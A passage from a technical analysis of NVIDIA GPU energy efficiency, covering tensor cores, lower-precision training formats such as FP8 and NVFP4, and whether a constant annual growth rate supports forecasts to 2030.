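Much of that increase came from removing hardware for 64-bit arithmetic. Scientific simulations need FP64, and the C2050 could run it at half its FP32 rate. The M40, which NVIDIA sold for machine learning, runs it at about a thirty-fifth. According to AnandTech, TSMC made both the M40 and NVIDIA's K40 of two years before at 28 nm, but the M40 was about 30% more efficient at FP32. The K40 still ran FP64 at a third of its FP32 rate. Removing 64-bit hardware can only help once, and NVIDIA put it back in the P100 and V100.

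FP32 efficiency fell between the V100 and the A100, while FP16 efficiency on tensor cores rose by 87%. The transistor count grew by a factor of 2.6, but the number of FP32 cores grew by only 35%. NVIDIA used the additional transistors for larger tensor cores, more on-chip memory and other circuits. FP32 cores per billion transistors therefore fell by almost half, which outweighed the drop in energy per transistor.

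The slow growth of FP32 efficiency after 2017 was thus largely a design choice, as the L40 shows. NVIDIA released it a month after the H100, and it is three times as efficient at FP32 because it has many more FP32 cores relative to its power. But on FP16 tensor-core arithmetic it manages only about 0.6 trillion operations per joule, less than half of the H100's 1.4 trillion. From the C2050 to the L40, FP32 efficiency rose 41% a year, nearly as fast as it grew before 2017. The L40 may not sustain its peak clock within 300 watts, so its real FP32 advantage over the H100 is probably smaller, but it is unlikely to disappear.

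The L40 and the gaming cards in Epoch's 2023 sample would have partly offset the slow FP32 growth of the flagship training chips. The mix of products in a dataset therefore affects an FP32 trend more after 2017 than before.

### One instruction for 64 multiplications

For each multiply-accumulate step, an ordinary core must fetch an instruction, decode it and read the numbers from nearby storage, besides doing the arithmetic. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, estimates in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) that this overhead uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction, based on energy figures for a 45 nm process. One FP16 multiply-accumulate uses 1.5 picojoules, a twentieth as much.

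The overhead is larger on a general-purpose processor. Dally puts the energy of one instruction at 250 picojoules on an ARM core that reorders its instructions to run faster, nearly 8,000 times the energy of the 16-bit integer addition it might perform. GPUs reduce this overhead by having one instruction direct many cores, and chips built for a single task reduce it further. The lecture slides of Stanford CS149 (2025) cite a measurement in which a dedicated circuit for Fourier transforms matched a processor core's performance using about a hundredth of the power.

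Tensor cores apply the same idea to matrices, with one instruction covering all 64 multiply-accumulate steps of a 4×4 matrix multiplication. Dally's estimates, with the number of steps added, show the effect:

| FP16 instruction | Multiply-accumulate steps | Arithmetic, pJ | Overhead, pJ | Total per step, pJ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single multiply-accumulate | 1 | 1.5 | 30 | 31.5 |
| Four-element dot product | 4 | 6 | 30 | 9.0 |
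| 4×4 matrix multiplication | 64 | 110 | 30 | 2.2 |

Doing the 64 steps separately would take 64 × 31.5 = 2,016 picojoules. The matrix instruction takes 110 + 30 = 140, about one fourteenth as much. Almost all of the saving is overhead, which falls from 95% of the total to 21%. (Dally's own percentages are hard to compare, because those for the simpler instructions express overhead relative to arithmetic, while those for the matrix instructions match its share of the total.)

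The data sheets show a smaller jump than fourteenfold, partly because the P100 already did two steps per FP16 instruction. It packed two 16-bit numbers into each 32-bit slot, which let it run FP16 at twice its FP32 rate. On Dally's figures, each step then takes 16.5 picojoules, and moving to matrix instructions gives a 7.5-fold gain.

The V100's tensor cores run FP16 four times as fast as its ordinary cores, which reach about 31 trillion FLOP/s according to Epoch AI. The remaining factor of 1.5 in the sixfold jump came from improvements that also raised FP32 speed, chiefly 43% more cores within the same TDP. NVIDIA lists the A100 at 78 trillion FLOP/s on ordinary cores and 312 trillion on tensor cores, the same fourfold ratio.

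However, that factor of four reflects how many tensor-core operations NVIDIA fitted onto the chip, not how many joules each one uses, because both rates are divided by the same TDP. Dally's picojoule estimates are more direct evidence of the physical saving, although they are for an older process and include only the instruction and its operands.

Dally's estimates leave out much of a chip's energy use. A V100 running at its peak and drawing its full 300 watts would use 4.8 picojoules per multiply-accumulate step, more than twice Dally's estimate of 2.2. Since the V100's 12 nm transistors need much less energy than 45 nm ones, well over half of its power must go to other things, such as memory, communication between parts of the chip, and leakage. This is another reason why a fourteenfold saving on instructions didn't make the whole chip fourteen times as efficient.

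### Smaller multipliers

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a significand that holds its digits. A circuit multiplies two such numbers by adding their exponents and multiplying their significands. Multiplying the significands works like long multiplication, with every bit of one multiplied by every bit of the other, so the circuit's size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits in the significand.

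FP32 has 24 significant bits and FP16 has 11. The multiplier for FP32 therefore needs 24² = 576 one-bit products against 11² = 121 for FP16, a ratio of 4.8. Dally reports almost the same ratio in chip area, 7,700 square micrometers against 1,640 at 45 nm. The energy figures, which Stanford's Mark Horowitz published in 2014, differ somewhat less:

| Operation at 45 nm | FP32, pJ | FP16, pJ | Ratio |
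| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply | 3.7 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Add | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Multiply and add | 4.6 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Narrower number formats save little energy if every operation still needs its own instruction. With 30 picojoules of overhead, moving one multiply-accumulate from FP32 to FP16 reduces the total from 34.6 to 31.5 picojoules, or 9%. For a matrix instruction that performs 64 multiply-accumulates, the same change would cut the total from about 324 picojoules to 140, or 57%. In practice, FP16 also halves the data to be fetched, so the 9% saving would be somewhat larger.

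This makes it hard to divide the credit between tensor cores and number formats. Going from single FP32 operations to FP16 matrix instructions reduces the energy per step by a factor of about 16, but the share due to each change depends on which is counted first, and neither order is more correct. If the format changes first, it accounts for a factor of 1.1 and the matrix instruction for 14. If the matrix instruction comes first, it accounts for a factor of 6.8 and the format for 2.3.

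Both changes also reached NVIDIA's customers within little more than a year, so a trend fitted to annual data can't separate them.

### Fewer bytes per operation

Moving data can take far more energy than calculating with it. In Horowitz's figures, reading a 32-bit number from a small memory on the chip takes 5 picojoules, about as much as an FP32 multiply and add. Reading it from the main memory chips takes 640 picojoules, about 140 times as much as the multiply and add. Newer memory uses less energy, but the gap remains large.

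Matrix multiplication avoids most of this energy use by reusing data. Multiplying two n×n matrices takes n³ multiply-accumulate steps on only 2n² input numbers, so each number takes part in n steps. If the chip can hold large blocks of both matrices close to its cores, it can do hundreds of operations for every number it loads from main memory. NVIDIA lists better sharing of operands among the improvements in the A100's tensor cores.

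Designers relied on this reuse more and more. At peak speed, the C2050 did 7 FP32 operations for each byte its memory could deliver. The V100 did 139 on its tensor cores, and the H100 does 295. To match the C2050's ratio, the H100 would need about 40 times its actual bandwidth, and the memory alone would use far more power than the chip's TDP allows.

From the C2050 to the H100, memory bandwidth per watt grew 19% a year, while the best peak efficiency grew 61% a year, counting the C2050's FP32 rate as its 16-bit rate. Part of the gain in peak FLOP/s per watt is therefore available only to workloads that reuse numbers enough after loading them from main memory. Training a large language model does this to a considerable extent, because it mostly consists of multiplying large matrices. A workload that uses each number once per load would have gained closer to 19% a year.

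### Which gains can happen again

Dally gave the best-known breakdown of NVIDIA's progress in a talk. He counted a thousandfold increase in the speed of a single chip running trained models, from the K20X of 2012 to the H100, and attributed a factor of 16 to number formats, 12.5 to complex instructions, 2.5 to manufacturing and 2 to sparsity. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, an NVIDIA blog post about the talk, Merritt contrasts these gains with those of an earlier period, when engineers could rely on ever smaller and faster chips.

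The thousandfold figure measures speed rather than efficiency, and it compares FP32 with sparse 8-bit arithmetic. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended the comparison to the B200 and reported that speed rose 5,000-fold and efficiency 1,250-fold in twelve years, which implies that power per chip rose about fourfold.

NVIDIA's published peak speeds give a different breakdown of the original thousandfold increase. FP32 speed on ordinary cores rose by a factor of 17 between the K20X and the H100. Switching to FP16 on tensor cores gives another factor of 15, and 8-bit numbers and sparsity each give a factor of 2. Dally's factor of 16 for formats matches the square of the fourfold reduction from 32 bits to 8, and a multiplier's size scales roughly with the square of the number of bits. On the data sheets, halving the number of bits usually only doubles the speed.

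His factor of 2.5 for manufacturing looks low. From the M40 to the H100, which also spans 28 nm to 5 nm, energy per transistor per cycle fell sixfold. Some of that came from better circuit design, but manufacturing also provided the tenfold increase in transistors that made large tensor cores possible. Still, by either estimate, smaller transistors did not produce most of the gain.

Cutting instruction overhead further can't produce a second jump in efficiency like the one in 2017, because little overhead is left to remove. In Dally's example, overhead is 30 of the 140 picojoules in a matrix instruction, so removing it would raise operations per joule by only 27%. NVIDIA later enlarged the tensor core from 64 multiply-accumulate steps per cycle in the V100 to 256 in the A100 and 512 in the H100. If one instruction covered 512 steps at the same 30 picojoules of overhead, the overhead would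 be about 3% of the total. The true share is higher because larger matrices need more operands.

Giving tensor cores more of the chip has a limit too. The ratio of FP16 tensor-core speed to ordinary FP32 speed doubled from 8 on the V100 to 16 on the A100, then fell to 15 on the H100. NVIDIA could remove more of the ordinary cores, but training still needs some of them for steps other than matrix multiplication.

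Narrower number formats save energy each time developers can adopt one. This happened again with 8-bit formats and is happening now with 4-bit ones, but only a few bits are left to remove. Sparsity could double the dense rates in the table, though only once for any given pattern of zeros.

Of the mechanisms here, only transistor shrinking recurred with nearly every generation, although each step now improves efficiency less than it did under Dennard scaling. Designers can also lower the voltage at any time, but the chip then runs slower. Dally describes an NVIDIA test chip that runs at 0.46 to 1.05 volts and 152 to 1,760 MHz. Each switch takes about a fifth as much energy at the lowest voltage as at the highest. But if the lowest clock goes with the lowest voltage, matching the full-speed chip would require nearly twelve times as much silicon. While chips are expensive, running them that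 slowly makes little economic sense.

Data movement may offer more room for improvement, since well over half of the V100's power went to things other than instructions and arithmetic. Dally expects a further tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement combined, but gives no date. Unlike switching to a smaller format, moving data more efficiently requires new memory, packaging or circuits. NVIDIA's bandwidth per watt has grown by 19% a year, which suggests progress will be slow.

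Even the 26% annual growth since the V100 was only partly repeatable. Of the 3.4-fold gain from the V100 to the H100, a factor of about 2 (14% a year) came from lower energy per transistor per cycle, and a factor of about 1.7 (11% a year) came from fitting more tensor-core arithmetic into each billion transistors. Growth can continue at 26% with a fixed number format only if both trends persist, or if one speeds up enough to make up for a slowdown in the other.

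## How lower-precision number formats change the trend

The 26% annual growth since the V100 excludes the gains from switching to a narrower number format. An H100 does twice as many operations per joule in FP8 as in FP16, and NVIDIA's next generation of GPUs, Blackwell, doubles the rate again in FP4. In theory, moving from 16 bits to 4 quadruples operations per joule, as much as six years of growth at 26%.

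### Why half the bits give twice the speed

The registers and wires that feed a tensor core carry a fixed number of bits per clock cycle, so halving the bits in each number doubles how many numbers arrive. The multipliers shrink by more than half, but the circuits that add up the products shrink less because they keep working in higher precision. Designers usually provide enough arithmetic circuits to keep up with the data, so peak FLOP/s doubles. The chip, its cooling and its TDP stay the same.

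According to NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), the tensor cores in the GB200, a module that contains Blackwell B200 GPUs, run 8-bit formats twice as fast as the 16-bit format BF16 and 4-bit formats four times as fast. Blackwell's 6-bit formats run no faster than its 8-bit ones. Semiconductor Engineering's *New AI Data Types Emerge* explains that this can happen when a chip stores numbers in 6 bits and unpacks them to 8 bits for the arithmetic, which saves memory but no computing time.

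The other exception is the GB300, which contains B300 GPUs. Its FP4 rate is three times its FP8 rate and six times its BF16 rate. Epoch AI lists the same 16-bit rate, 2,500 trillion FLOP/s, for the GPUs in both modules. Peak FP4 speed therefore rose by half in one year, while peak 16-bit speed did not change.

NVIDIA's data-center GPUs gained FP16 arithmetic in 2016, FP8 in 2022 and FP4 in 2024. If each halving of bit width doubles peak FLOP/s per watt, these two halvings average out to 19% growth a year over the eight years, but the gains came in two jumps at the end of the period. They also can't continue for long, because at one halving every four years, formats would reach a single bit in 2032. An FP4 number has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one significand bit, so it can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these.

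### Huang's law

NVIDIA's best-known measure of its own progress includes gains from lower-precision formats. At the Computex trade show in June 2024, chief executive Jensen Huang showed a chart on which GPU performance had risen 1,000-fold in eight years, from the P100 to Blackwell. Such gains are known as Huang's law. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the chart compares 19 trillion FP16 operations per second on the P100 with 20,000 trillion sparse FP4 operations per second on the B200.

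The Next Platform's *Nvidia Unfolds GPU, Interconnect Roadmaps Out To 2027* (2024) and The Decoder's *Nvidia's Blackwell can train GPT-4 in 10 days* both name the slower B100 as the newer chip. But Epoch's 16-bit rate for the B100 implies only about 14,000 trillion sparse FP4 operations per second. The 20,000 matches the B200 as it runs in the GB200, whose other rates show how much each choice adds:

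| Blackwell rate compared with the P100's FP16 rate | Trillion FLOP/s | Gain in speed | Annual growth over eight years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense FP16 | 2,500 | 132x | 84% |
| Sparse FP16 | 5,000 | 263x | 101% |
| Dense FP4 | 10,000 | 526x | 119% |
| Sparse FP4 | 20,000 | 1,053x | 139% |

Del Sozzo and colleagues give the last rate as 138% a year. They object that Huang's law rests on only five GPUs or chip generations and mixes formats with different capabilities. They also consider it implausible, for physical and functional reasons, that the number of bits can keep falling. In their own data, the fastest growth is 73% a year, for sparse 16-bit speed across all 102 GPUs.

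Lower-precision formats account for a little over half of that gap. Removing the factor of four, as The Next Platform does, leaves a 263x increase, or 101% a year. Most of the remaining 28 percentage points probably come from the choice of starting chip, since the P100 was NVIDIA's last flagship without tensor cores.

Huang's chart also measures speed without adjusting for power, and a Blackwell GPU uses several times as much power as a P100. By Zheng and colleagues' figures, dense FP16 efficiency rose 32-fold from the P100 to the B200, or 54% a year. Counting FP4 and sparsity would make the increase 257-fold, or 100% a year. Six more years at that rate would make chips 64 times as efficient, while Epoch projects a fourfold increase.

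The best argument for counting format gains is that developers care about the cost of a trained model, regardless of the format used to train it. If a model trained in 4 bits is as good as one trained in 16, the savings are real. Halving the number of bits also halves the data a chip has to move. A 16-bit trend would show no gain in speed from the B200 to the B300, even though the B300 is substantially better for developers who can use FP4.

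There is good reason to include lower-precision formats in a history of GPU progress. But extending a growth rate that counts their gains to 2030 is harder to defend, because so few bits are left to remove.

### Counting bits instead of operations

One way to compare chips across formats is to multiply the peak rate by the number of bits in the format. Epoch AI does this in an analysis of AI chip performance per dollar, and calls the result bit-operations per second. For the H100, 990 trillion × 16 bits and 1,979 trillion × 8 bits both come to about 15,800 trillion. As long as halving the bits exactly doubles the speed, adding a lower-precision format doesn't raise a chip's bit-operations per second, and this measure grows at the same rate as dense 16-bit operations per second.

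Epoch finds that the GB300 has roughly 200 times the P100's performance by this measure. The figure evidently uses the GB300's FP4 rate, because 15,000 trillion × 4 bits is 197 times the P100's 19 trillion × 16 bits. At 16 bits, the GB300 would be only 132 times as fast. The measure therefore removes the ordinary doublings but keeps the B300's extra FP4 capacity, which doesn't help developers who train in 16 or 8 bits.

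Measuring efficiency in bit-operations per joule also hides the savings from changing formats. A developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training may use half as much energy for the same model, but the chip's bit-operations per joule don't change. A power forecast based on this measure would still need a separate factor for the format, and the forecaster would have to decide how large it is and when it takes effect.

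### Turning a step into an annual rate

EPRI handles this by spreading the step over several years. If efficiency grows by a fraction g each year at a fixed format, and a format change multiplies it by S at some point during T years, the combined annual growth rate is

(1 + g) × S^(1/T) − 1

EPRI assumes that FLOP/s per watt grows 33% a year and that a switch to 8-bit training adds one doubling over five years. The combined annual growth factor is 1.33 × 2^(1/5) = 1.53, which EPRI gives as 1.52, or 52% a year. It presents 33% and 52% as plausible scenarios, not as bounds.

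The conversion is exact at the end of the five years, when efficiency is 1.33⁵ × 2 = 8.3 times its starting value, but it can be wrong at any other date. If developers switched in the first year, efficiency would be 2.7 times its starting value by the end of that year, compared with 1.5 on the smooth curve. Extending the curve to ten years would give a factor of about 69, twice the correct 35, because it would count the single doubling twice. The annual rate also depends on the length of the forecast. With the same doubling, it is 68% over three years and 43% over ten.

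A doubling for a lower-precision format should be added only if the underlying growth rate excludes format changes. EPRI's rate does, because it averages a rate for FP32 and a rate for FP16. Adding the doubling to Huang's law would count the move to 8 bits twice. Del Sozzo and colleagues' 55% growth rate is a less obvious case, because it already includes the change from FP32 to FP16. Adding another doubling to it would mean assuming two format changes, one explicitly and one implicitly by extending the trend.

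If a forecast starts from a run that already uses 8 bits, switching to 8 bits adds no further gain. Growth in 16-bit efficiency and the gain from lower precision also may not be independent, as the B300 shows. If NVIDIA keeps using new transistors for FP4, 16-bit efficiency will grow more slowly than it did in the past. Multiplying the historical 16-bit rate by the B300's sixfold FP4 advantage would then count some of the same transistors twice.

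### Training in 8 bits

Large models can be trained mostly in 8 bits with little loss of quality. In 2024, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 this way on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The model has 671 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, and uses 37 billion of them for each token. In tests on smaller models, DeepSeek found that the 8-bit format FP8 changed the training loss, a measure of prediction error, by less than 0.25% compared with the 16-bit format BF16. NVIDIA followed in 2025 with a 56-billion-parameter Nemotron-H model, trained in FP8 on 20 trillion tokens.

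NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* compares two 8-billion-parameter models, each trained on 1 trillion tokens in BF16, two 8-bit formats and one 4-bit format. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, every low-precision version scored within one percentage point of its BF16 counterpart. Scores on ARC-Challenge, a science test, differed from BF16 by up to three points in both directions, so benchmarks like these are too noisy to reveal a small loss of quality.

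### Training in 4 bits

FP4 has too few possible values to represent a model's numbers well on its own, so NVIDIA's version, NVFP4, divides the numbers into blocks of 16 that share an 8-bit scale factor. Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.30. Since the largest FP4 value is 6, the scale is 0.30/6 = 0.05. The chip then stores 0.11 as 2, because 0.11/0.05 = 2.2, and reads it back as 0.10. It stores 0.01 as 0. Including its share of the scale factor, each number takes 4.5 bits.

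NVIDIA uses several techniques to limit the damage from FP4's low precision. It rounds gradients, which determine how training adjusts each parameter, up or down at random, with probabilities that keep the average right. For example, 2.2 becomes 2 in 80% of cases and 3 in 20%. Before one of the three matrix multiplications in each layer, it mixes neighboring numbers so that one very large value doesn't make the rest of its block round to zero. It also keeps some layers in higher precision, because training diverged when every linear layer used FP4.

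*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* tests this method on a 12-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens. The loss stayed within 1% of the loss in an FP8 run for most of training, and the gap grew to slightly more than 1.5% near the end. The 4-bit model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the 8-bit model scored 62.62%. The 4-bit model was about three points worse at coding and two points better on multilingual tests.

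NVIDIA then used NVFP4 for models it released. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model trained on 25 trillion tokens, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) one with 550 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens. Multiplying active parameters by tokens by six gives the approximate computation in each run:

| Model | Active parameters, billion | Tokens, trillion | Main format | Training computation, FLOP |
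| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 | 14.8 | FP8 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Nemotron-H | 56 | 20 | FP8 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ |
| NVIDIA's 12B test model | 12 | 10 | NVFP4 | 0.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 12 | 25 | NVFP4 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 | 20 | NVFP4 | 6.6 × 10²⁴ |

Between September 2025 and June 2026, the largest published 4-bit training run grew about ninefold and matched the size of Nemotron-H's. It was still a sixth the size of the run for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in 16 bits in 2024.

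To compare Ultra's 4-bit training with BF16, NVIDIA took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched them to BF16 and trained them for another 74 billion tokens, instead of training a second full model. The 4-bit model's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than the BF16 copies' loss. Training also became unstable at one point, but switching to BF16 didn't fix this, so the 4-bit format was probably not the cause.

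By the end of training, 7% of the parameters in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super had a gradient of exactly zero, a side effect of rounding small numbers to zero. In a comparison on a smaller model, the 4-bit format NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16 after 1 trillion tokens. The number of zero gradients returned to normal when NVIDIA switched the 4-bit model back to BF16.

Closing a small gap in loss can take much more computation. If loss falls with roughly the 0.05 power of training computation, a typical estimate for language models, closing a gap of 0.4% takes about 8% more computation and closing one of 1.5% takes about 35% more. Ultra's gap would therefore offset little of the benefit of FP4, while the 12-billion-parameter model's gap would offset a large part of it. NVIDIA found that switching to BF16 for the last part of training reduces the gap.

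Better methods may also reduce the gap to BF16. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that a correction for unusually large values cut the gap from 0.94% to 0.59% in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. It also tested reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Training in NVFP4 while generating the attempts in FP8 came within 2% of the BF16 result. As of October 2026, *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) still lists later training stages and larger production runs among the cases that its comparison of 4-bit methods does not settle.

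### How much of the gain reaches a training run

EPRI doubted that 8-bit training would double efficiency in practice, and NVIDIA's measurements support that doubt. On the GB200, Llama 3 8B trained at 1,165 trillion FLOP/s per GPU in BF16, 1,547 trillion in FP8 and 1,850 trillion in NVFP4. The speedups over BF16 were 1.33x and 1.59x, well below the 2x and 4x on the data sheet. Utilization fell from 47% of peak in BF16 to 31% in FP8 and 19% in NVFP4.

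Narrower formats speed up only the matrix multiplications, so a whole training run speeds up by less. If matrix multiplications take half the time in a BF16 run, doubling their speed makes the run 1/(0.5 + 0.25) = 1.33 times as fast, and quadrupling it makes the run 1/(0.5 + 0.125) = 1.6 times as fast. These figures are close to NVIDIA's results, but partly by luck, since the NVFP4 run also used larger batches and kept four layers in BF16. Under these assumptions, even infinitely fast matrix multiplication would only double the run's speed.

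Larger models spend more of their time on matrix multiplication, so they should gain more from lower precision. *Quartet II* (2026) reports that the speedup of FP4 over BF16 rises from 1.48x for a 3.3-billion-parameter model to 1.68x for an 11-billion-parameter one. But the layers kept in higher precision limit the speedup, and in NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model these were 16% of the linear layers. If all linear layers need equal work, their multiplications would run 1/(0.16 + 0.84/4) = 2.7 times as fast as in BF16 on a GB200, and 3.3 times as fast on a GB300.

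The energy saving may also exceed the speedup, because a GPU that spends more of its time waiting for data or doing other steps may draw less power. If power stayed constant, replacing EPRI's doubling with the measured 1.33x would lower its figure from 52% a year to 41%.

### When developers will switch

Epoch AI's August 2024 forecast, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, predicted that training runs would switch to 8 bits by 2030. It cited as evidence the existing model Inflection-2 and an Anthropic co-founder's suggestion that FP8 would become standard at leading laboratories. It included no further gain from 4-bit training.

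The 8-bit assumption now looks cautious. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) found that FP16 and BF16 were each used in half of new models about three years after their introduction and became the default within five. Extrapolating from this, Epoch expected FP8 to be standard by around 2028. It could identify the training format of only 272 of 837 notable models, and the rest included many recent high-profile models. Early adopters tend to develop unusually large models, so the largest training runs may switch sooner than average.

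If 4-bit training follows the same pattern from NVIDIA's first long run in 2025, half of new models would use it by about 2028 and it would be the default by 2030. This is less certain, because the largest published 4-bit runs come from NVIDIA, which sells the chips. Epoch's efficiency forecast is probably too low because it leaves out FP4, but by much less than a factor of two if the gains stay near today's. In NVIDIA's Llama 3 test, moving from 8 bits to 4 made training only 20% faster.

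## Whether a constant annual rate is a sound basis for projection

Epoch's 2024 projection assumes that peak efficiency at a fixed number format will keep growing 28% a year until 2030. The case for this rests on four premises:

1. Past efficiency fits an exponential.
2. Every data point measures the same quantity.
3. The causes of past growth will persist, or equally strong ones will replace them.
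4. Six years is a short projection from fourteen years of data.

All four are partly true. NVIDIA and AMD have also released enough chips since August 2024 to check the projection directly. By late 2026, the 16-bit efficiency of NVIDIA's newest GPU was about half of what 28% annual growth from the H100 would have produced, while its 8-bit efficiency was at or above the projected level.

### A good fit can hide a change of rate

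The R² of 0.96 that Del Sozzo and colleagues report for FP16 efficiency is the share of the variation in log efficiency that their fitted line accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ(ln Eᵢ − ln Êᵢ)² / Σ(ln Eᵢ − m)²

Here Êᵢ is the efficiency on the fitted line at chip i's release date, and m is the average of ln E. When efficiency grows a thousandfold, ln E for the oldest and newest chips is far from m, which makes the denominator large. A chip whose efficiency is half of Êᵢ then barely lowers R², even though an error of that size would matter a lot in a forecast.

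A constant growth rate of 27% a year fits the FP32 efficiency of NVIDIA's six flagship training GPUs from 2010 to 2022 with an R² of 0.88, even though growth slowed from 44% a year to 12% around 2017.

The alternative is a line that bends at some date T:

ln E = a + b₁ min(t, T) + b₂ max(t − T, 0)

If the growth rate is allowed to change at the V100's release in June 2017, least squares gives growth of 42% a year before that date and 10% a year after. This raises R² only modestly, to 0.98, but greatly lowers the forecast for 2030. Efficiency would grow 4.2-fold in six more years at a constant 27%, but only 1.8-fold at 10%.

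A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has an extra parameter. Anyone who picks the year of the bend, T, after looking at the data will probably find a bend even in steady growth with random scatter, and six chips are too few to rule out scatter as the explanation for the 2017 bend. That bend is credible mainly because it has an obvious cause, the arrival of tensor cores.

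The same event appears as a jump in the 16-bit data. A forecaster can allow for it by adding a constant to ln E from T onward, so that the slope describes only the growth before and after the jump.

### Koomey's law

A much longer record of computing efficiency has the same problem. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, collected efficiency figures for computers going back to the 1940s and reported that computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled every 1.6 years over the whole period (Koomey, 2010), a trend known as Koomey's law. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the doubling time as 1.57 years, equivalent to growth of 55% a year.

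By 2010, growth had already been slower for about a decade. The original study did not examine the years after 2000 in detail. *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, by Koomey, re-analyzes the same data and finds that efficiency doubled every 2.6 years after 2000, which is growth of 31% a year. Data from AMD for 2008 to 2016 lie almost exactly on this slower trend. Koomey attributes the change to the end of Dennard scaling.

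The rate had varied before that too. Koomey writes in *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis* that efficiency grew faster than average in the era of vacuum tubes and during the switch to transistors, then more slowly while computers used discrete transistors. From 1975, the efficiency of desktop computers doubled every 1.5 years.

EPRI cites Koomey's law as one reason to expect AI chips to improve by at least 26% a year, because computers have become 30% to 55% more efficient annually since 1950. But that range reflects a decline from about 55% before the slowdown to about 30% after it, so only the lower figure is recent.

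Supercomputers have improved at about the slower rate. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2025) examined the Green500, a ranking of supercomputers by FLOP/s per watt. The top machine's efficiency rose from 4.5 billion FLOP/s per watt in late 2013 to 65.4 billion in 2023, or roughly 31% a year. These figures come from running a benchmark on whole machines, so they avoid the problems with data-sheet peaks and TDP. However, the benchmark uses 64-bit arithmetic, which NVIDIA has recently cut back in favor of AI. Benhari and colleagues also found that the top efficiency had stagnated in the latest lists.

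Computing efficiency has therefore grown roughly exponentially for most of a century, but the rate has varied. The long record alone is a reasonable basis for predicting that efficiency will keep rising, but a much weaker basis for predicting growth of 28% a year rather than 15% or 40%.

### What counts as the same quantity

Suppose that a forecaster in April 2016 had projected the efficiency of NVIDIA's flagship GPU in September 2022. The P100 had just come out with 35 billion FP32 operations per joule, and FP32 efficiency had grown 44% a year since the C2050. Extending that rate for six and a half years gives

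35 × 1.44^6.5 ≈ 375 billion operations per joule

The H100 came out in September 2022 with 96 billion FP32 operations per joule on its ordinary cores, so the forecast was about four times too high. On its tensor cores, the H100 did 1,414 billion FP16 operations per joule, so the forecast was also nearly four times too low. (Treating both periods as exactly six years gives 290 billion, which is three times too high for FP32 and five times too low for FP16.)

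The forecaster could have expected 16-bit arithmetic to become standard, since the P100 already ran FP16 at twice its FP32 rate. Applying the same growth rate to the P100's 71 billion FP16 operations per joule gives 760 billion. This is still only about half of what the H100 achieved, because the forecaster could not have predicted tensor cores from the data.

A projection could track efficiency in the best format available for training, rather than on a fixed type of circuit, because developers use whatever trains models most cheaply. That definition is sensible and makes the FP32 miss irrelevant, but efficiency measured this way rises in jumps, as in 2017, and its long-run growth has been well above 28% a year. The 1.28x rate is close to the growth of FP32 on ordinary cores, and Epoch accounts for the move to 8-bit training separately. Its projection therefore depends on continued growth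 at a fixed format, which can be tested against chips released since 2022.

### Chips released since the H100

A constant growth rate of 28% a year predicts the B200's efficiency well. The chip does 2.25 trillion dense FP16 operations per joule, 59% more than the H100. Growth at that rate over the two years between the chips' first shipments would have given 2.32 trillion, which is 3% too high.

Even this comparison depends on the choice of dates. Epoch AI dates the B200 to March 2024, when NVIDIA announced it, and the H100 to September 2022. Those dates are eighteen months apart, which would put growth at 37% a year instead of 26%.

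The B300 of 2025 did not improve on the B200's efficiency at 16 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues give it the same FP16 speed as the B200 and a TDP of 1,100 watts, which makes it 9% less efficient. In the GB300 module it runs somewhat faster, at 2,500 trillion FLOP/s, but uses more power. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* puts the next generation at about 1,800 watts per GPU, an increase of 400 watts, which implies about 1,400 for the B300. At that power, the B300 in the module performs 1.8 trillion operations per joule, 21% fewer than the B200.

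NVIDIA now lists systems containing its next GPU, Rubin, as available. Each GPU does 4,000 trillion dense FP16 operations a second, 17,500 trillion in FP8 and 35,000 trillion in FP4.

The efficiency of NVIDIA's Rubin GPU depends on a software setting. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes two default power profiles, at 1,800 and 2,300 watts. The higher one raises the power of a whole rack by 20% but improves performance by much less. Owners can also set other limits below 2,300 watts, and several large buyers have run earlier GPUs at reduced power to get more computation per watt.

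NVIDIA's specifications for a 100-megawatt data center suggest that many Rubin GPUs will run at the lower setting. The data center has 40,000 GPUs, which leaves 2,500 watts for each GPU and its share of the other processors, networking and cooling. If every GPU drew 2,300 watts, only 8 megawatts would remain for everything else.

| Chip | Year | Power limit, watts | Dense FP16, trillion FLOP/s | FP16, trillion FLOP per joule | Dense FP8, trillion FLOP/s | FP8, trillion FLOP per joule |
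| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA H100 SXM | 2022 | 700 | 990 | 1.4 | 1,979 | 2.8 |
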